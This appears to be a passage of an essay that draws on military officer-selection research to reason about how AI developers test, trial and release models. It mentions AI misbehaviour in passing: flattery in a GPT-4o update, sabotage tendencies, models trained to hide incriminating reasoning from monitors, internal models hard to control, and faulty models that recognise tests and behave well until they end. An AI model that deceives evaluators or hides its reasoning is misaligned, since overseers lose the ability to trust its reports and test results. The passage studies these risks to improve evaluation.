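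The equivalent for an AI model is to analyse its intended use. Suppose an insurer wants a model to settle claims. The insurer would list what the model can read, whom it can pay and which mistakes would be irreversible. It would find out who writes to the claims department, including fraudsters, and what pressures the work involves, such as a backlog or a monthly target. Then it would build tests from the cases its human staff had handled worst.

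An insurer can do this for one job, but the company that developed the model has to test it for many, as the OSS had to test people for dozens of jobs at once. The company can at least sample what its users do. OpenAI's replay of past conversations is the closest thing to a test of whether such sampling helps, and it gave better forecasts with the company's own recent conversations than with older public ones.

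### Combining scores by rule

Assessors who have a dozen scores for a candidate must combine them into one decision. The OSS staff did this by discussion. In 1954 Paul Meehl argued that a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores, usually predicts at least as well as an expert who weighs the same information in his head.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) compared the two methods in 25 samples of employees and students. With one partial exception, the experts had all the information used in the rule, and in many cases they had more. The table gives the average correlations, uncorrected for range restriction or unreliable criteria.

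| Outcome | Fixed rule | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Training results | .31 | .16 |
| Academic grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic achievement | .47 | .46 |

When an employer uses a rule, someone rated in the top half has about a 64% chance of also performing in the top half at work, up from 59%. This costs almost nothing, because the employer has already paid for the tests.

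The advantage of rules over experts may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Researchers set the weights for many of the rules using the same people whose results the rules then predicted, which overstates the rules' accuracy. Under the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though experts never predicted better on average. Rules with equal weights avoid the problem. In a sample of 141 police officers, an equally weighted total of assessment-centre scores correlated .28 with job performance, compared with .16 for the assessors' group judgement. Experts sometimes predict better than rules. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the rule.

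When experts predict less accurately than a formula, it is usually because they are inconsistent. An assessor may let a good interview outweigh poor references for one candidate but not for the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a formula built from the average weight an expert gives each piece of evidence predicts better than the expert does. On average, the exceptions experts make to these weights add little or no information.

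*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) provides further support. It pooled 39 studies in which assessors judged job candidates individually from several kinds of evidence. Their judgements predicted job performance, and did so better when the same assessor judged every candidate. Using several assessors for each candidate made no difference. Few studies tested either of these comparisons, and there were strong signs that studies with poor results had gone unpublished.

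The Regular Commissions Board had the same problem. When its members disagreed about a candidate, the president's or vice-president's mark stood. Dobson found that the board gave weight to dominance and liveliness, which predicted almost nothing, while a candidate's references and planning were more useful. A rule based on the board's own ratings correlated .24 with officers' later annual reports, compared with .15 for the board's grade. The rule's weights were derived from the same officers, so the gain would be smaller for other candidates.

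AI developers combine rules and judgement when they decide whether to release a model. Their safety frameworks set thresholds in advance, but people decide whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed one. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with using a fixed rule, and no developer has released enough major models for a proper comparison. Having few releases is not a reason to avoid a fixed rule, though. Kuncel and colleagues point out that an employer with few cases can take the weights for its hiring rule from published research or from the pooled opinion of several experts.

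However, averaging scores would be a dangerous way to decide whether to release a model, because skill at coding doesn't make up for a tendency to sabotage in the way that a manager's tact can make up for mediocre planning. A developer would do better to set a minimum score for each serious risk and refuse to release a model that falls below any of them.

A rule can only use information that someone has scored, so OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is a weaker case against rules than it looks. The company followed its numbers and ignored testers who felt that something was off, but nobody had scored those impressions. If each tester had rated the model's manner from 1 to 5 before the decision, a rule could have taken their unease into account.

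Rules for assessing AI models also need more upkeep than rules for assessing people. Kuncel and colleagues defend fixed rules partly by arguing that jobs change slowly and that a rule keeps working unless a good sign becomes a bad one. They know of no such reversal in the research on hiring, but one could easily happen with AI. For example, a model that never writes anything incriminating in its reasoning looks safe, but not if its developer trained it in a way that taught it to leave such things out.

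### Months of real work

Station S's assessment lasted three days and Station W's lasted one, but Station S was not visibly more accurate. Both stations could watch only staged tasks, whereas Sandhurst's staff lived and worked with cadets for months. In a ten-year follow-up of 269 officers that Dobson describes, Sandhurst's grades for character correlated .53 with the officers' later annual reports, while the selection board's grades correlated .30. In a five-year follow-up of 186 officers, the correlations were .38 for Sandhurst's rating of officer qualities and .11 for the board.

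This comparison is unfair to the board, partly because range restriction affected its grades more. Only men who had passed the board could be in the follow-up, and in the 1980s sample the board accepted 38% of candidates, while Sandhurst passed 87% of cadets. Correcting for range restriction raised the correlation with annual reports from .30 to .43 for Sandhurst and from .15 to .38 for the board. Even the corrected figures are not quite comparable, since the .38 refers to everyone who faced the board and the .43 to everyone who started at Sandhurst.

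Sandhurst also judged the men later, when training had already changed them. Regiments probably knew roughly how a new officer had done there, which could have influenced their reports. The officers who graded cadets and those who wrote the reports were also likely to admire the same kind of man. Months of observation probably predict better than a few days, but we can't tell from these figures how much better.

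When the board was unsure about a candidate, the Army could also observe him for longer. From 1977 it sent such candidates, if they were not graduates, to Rowallan Company, a demanding 12-week course, before they could start at Sandhurst. Over the first five years, 69% went on to Sandhurst, the Army discharged 17%, and the rest left by choice or for medical reasons. Those who went on did about as well as other cadets. At Sandhurst, 25% were above average and 7% failed, compared with 27% and 10% of cadets generally. We can't tell whether the course improved these men or only identified the better ones, but either way the Army gained good officers whom a stricter board would have turned away.

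### Putting a model on probation

AI developers can similarly give a new model to a small share of users, let their own employees use it first, or release it widely and monitor what it does. In each case they observe the model doing real work, so it has fewer signs that it is being tested.

How much developers learn from a trial depends on what they measure. OpenAI relied partly on thumbs-up ratings in its trial of the GPT-4o update, and these made the updated model's flattery look like an improvement. But when it monitored its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected an increase in unwanted actions.

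A short trial is also too small to rule out rare failures, and employees are not typical users. Few developers would let a model make the largest payments or run the most sensitive systems during a trial, so the trial shows how the model behaves when little is at stake.

Some developers may keep their strongest models internal indefinitely. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow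 its releases.

Anthropic is right that internal use has risks of its own. It keeps a model away from criminals and the general public, and its users know what to look out for. But a model that helps with a laboratory's research may have access to the code, computers and security systems that the laboratory depends on, so one failure there could do more damage than many failures in a public chatbot. Outsiders also cannot find faults that the staff have missed.

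### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

None of these practices keeps improving unless someone compares the predictions with the results. Dobson found that the parts of the Army that assessed young officers looked for different qualities and revised their lists without evidence of what had worked. He called this "rather like target shooting with a blindfold" and recommended that the Army check the board's predictions routinely.

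The OSS staff had similarly wanted an organisation to decide how it would measure success before it assessed anyone, and to record how many people had been failing until then. They also proposed a long trial period in which assessors would withhold their results from the organisation. It would hire as it always had, and the assessors could later find out how many of the people they would have rejected did well.

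To check whether a test was right to reject a model, a developer can have the model write new replies to past conversations and compare them with what the test predicted. Users never see these replies, which matters because nobody should release a dangerous model just to check a test. The comparison at least shows whether the test was rejecting models for faults that matter in ordinary use.

Whoever judges the outcome should not know the forecast. The Army found this hard to arrange because Sandhurst's staff knew which cadets had come through Rowallan, and so which ones the board had doubted, as well as who had won an Army scholarship to university. It is much easier with AI, because the developer can remove the models' names from the transcripts, mix the new model's conversations with the old one's, and give them to graders who have not seen the forecast. The people who repair the model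 need its test results, so the developer should make its final forecast for the repaired version.

As of 2026, OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer that publishes forecasts and checks them. It published its forecasting errors for GPT-5.4, but later changes to its simulation made it impossible to score the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. Other developers publish test results with their new models, but those results are forecasts only if someone states how often to expect the tested behavior in use.

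American state laws require some openness about safety, but apparently not this kind. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises the laws of California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish frameworks, and they must report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), says the Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

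According to these summaries, the laws don't require a developer to say how often it expects a model to misbehave, or to report afterwards how often it did. Incident reports will reveal some failures but not how many sessions went well. An auditor in Illinois could ask for both the expected and actual rates of misbehavior and, with little effort, find out which developers' tests predict how their models behave.

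### When a weak test is worth using

A modest correlation can still be valuable. Dobson estimated that about 45% of the Regular Commissions Board's candidates would have become officers whom their regiments rated better than "good", compared with about 60% of those the board accepted. He put the board's cost at £1.7 million a year and its benefit over choosing at random at more than £38 million, though the benefit figure depends on a rough rule for pricing good performance. He also thought that ordinary tests and structured interviews might do nearly as well for much less money.

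The value of a test also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In an invented example, a hidden fault in a new AI model would cause $2 billion of damage after release. The developer can instead delay the release, at a cost of $20 million, and we assume that it would then find and repair any fault. Delay is the cheaper choice whenever

chance of a fault × $2 billion > $20 million

which means whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%.

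The developer has a mediocre test that flags 60% of faulty models but also 20% of sound ones. Suppose first that the model is a small update with a 0.5% chance of having the fault. If the test flags it, the chance rises to about 1.5%, so the developer should delay, even though more than 98% of such flags are false alarms. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls to 0.25% and the developer should release it.

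Now suppose the model is a large advance with new capabilities and has a 5% chance of a fault. If it passes the test, the chance is still about 2.6%, which is above 1%, so the developer should delay release whatever the result. The table gives the average cost of each policy in millions of dollars. In the last row, the developer releases the same model but limits its permissions, which reduces the possible damage to $200 million.

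| Model | Always release | Always delay | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update | 10 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Large advance | 100 | 20 | 44.4 |
| Large advance with limits | 10 | 20 | 8.4 |

The correlation between the test and the fault is a poor guide to whether the developer should follow the test. It is about .07 for the small update, where following the test saves money, and about .21 for the large advance, where following the test costs more than twice as much as delaying. When the damage is limited, the same test becomes useful again because the developer can act on weaker evidence.

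The test would have to catch about 85% of faulty models instead of 60%, with no more false alarms, to clear the large advance without limits. A developer can seldom know whether its test is that good. It could plant faults in some models and count how many the test finds, but natural faults may be harder to detect. If faulty models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, the test may catch almost none of them, and a clear result leaves the chance of a fault at about 5%, or slightly higher.
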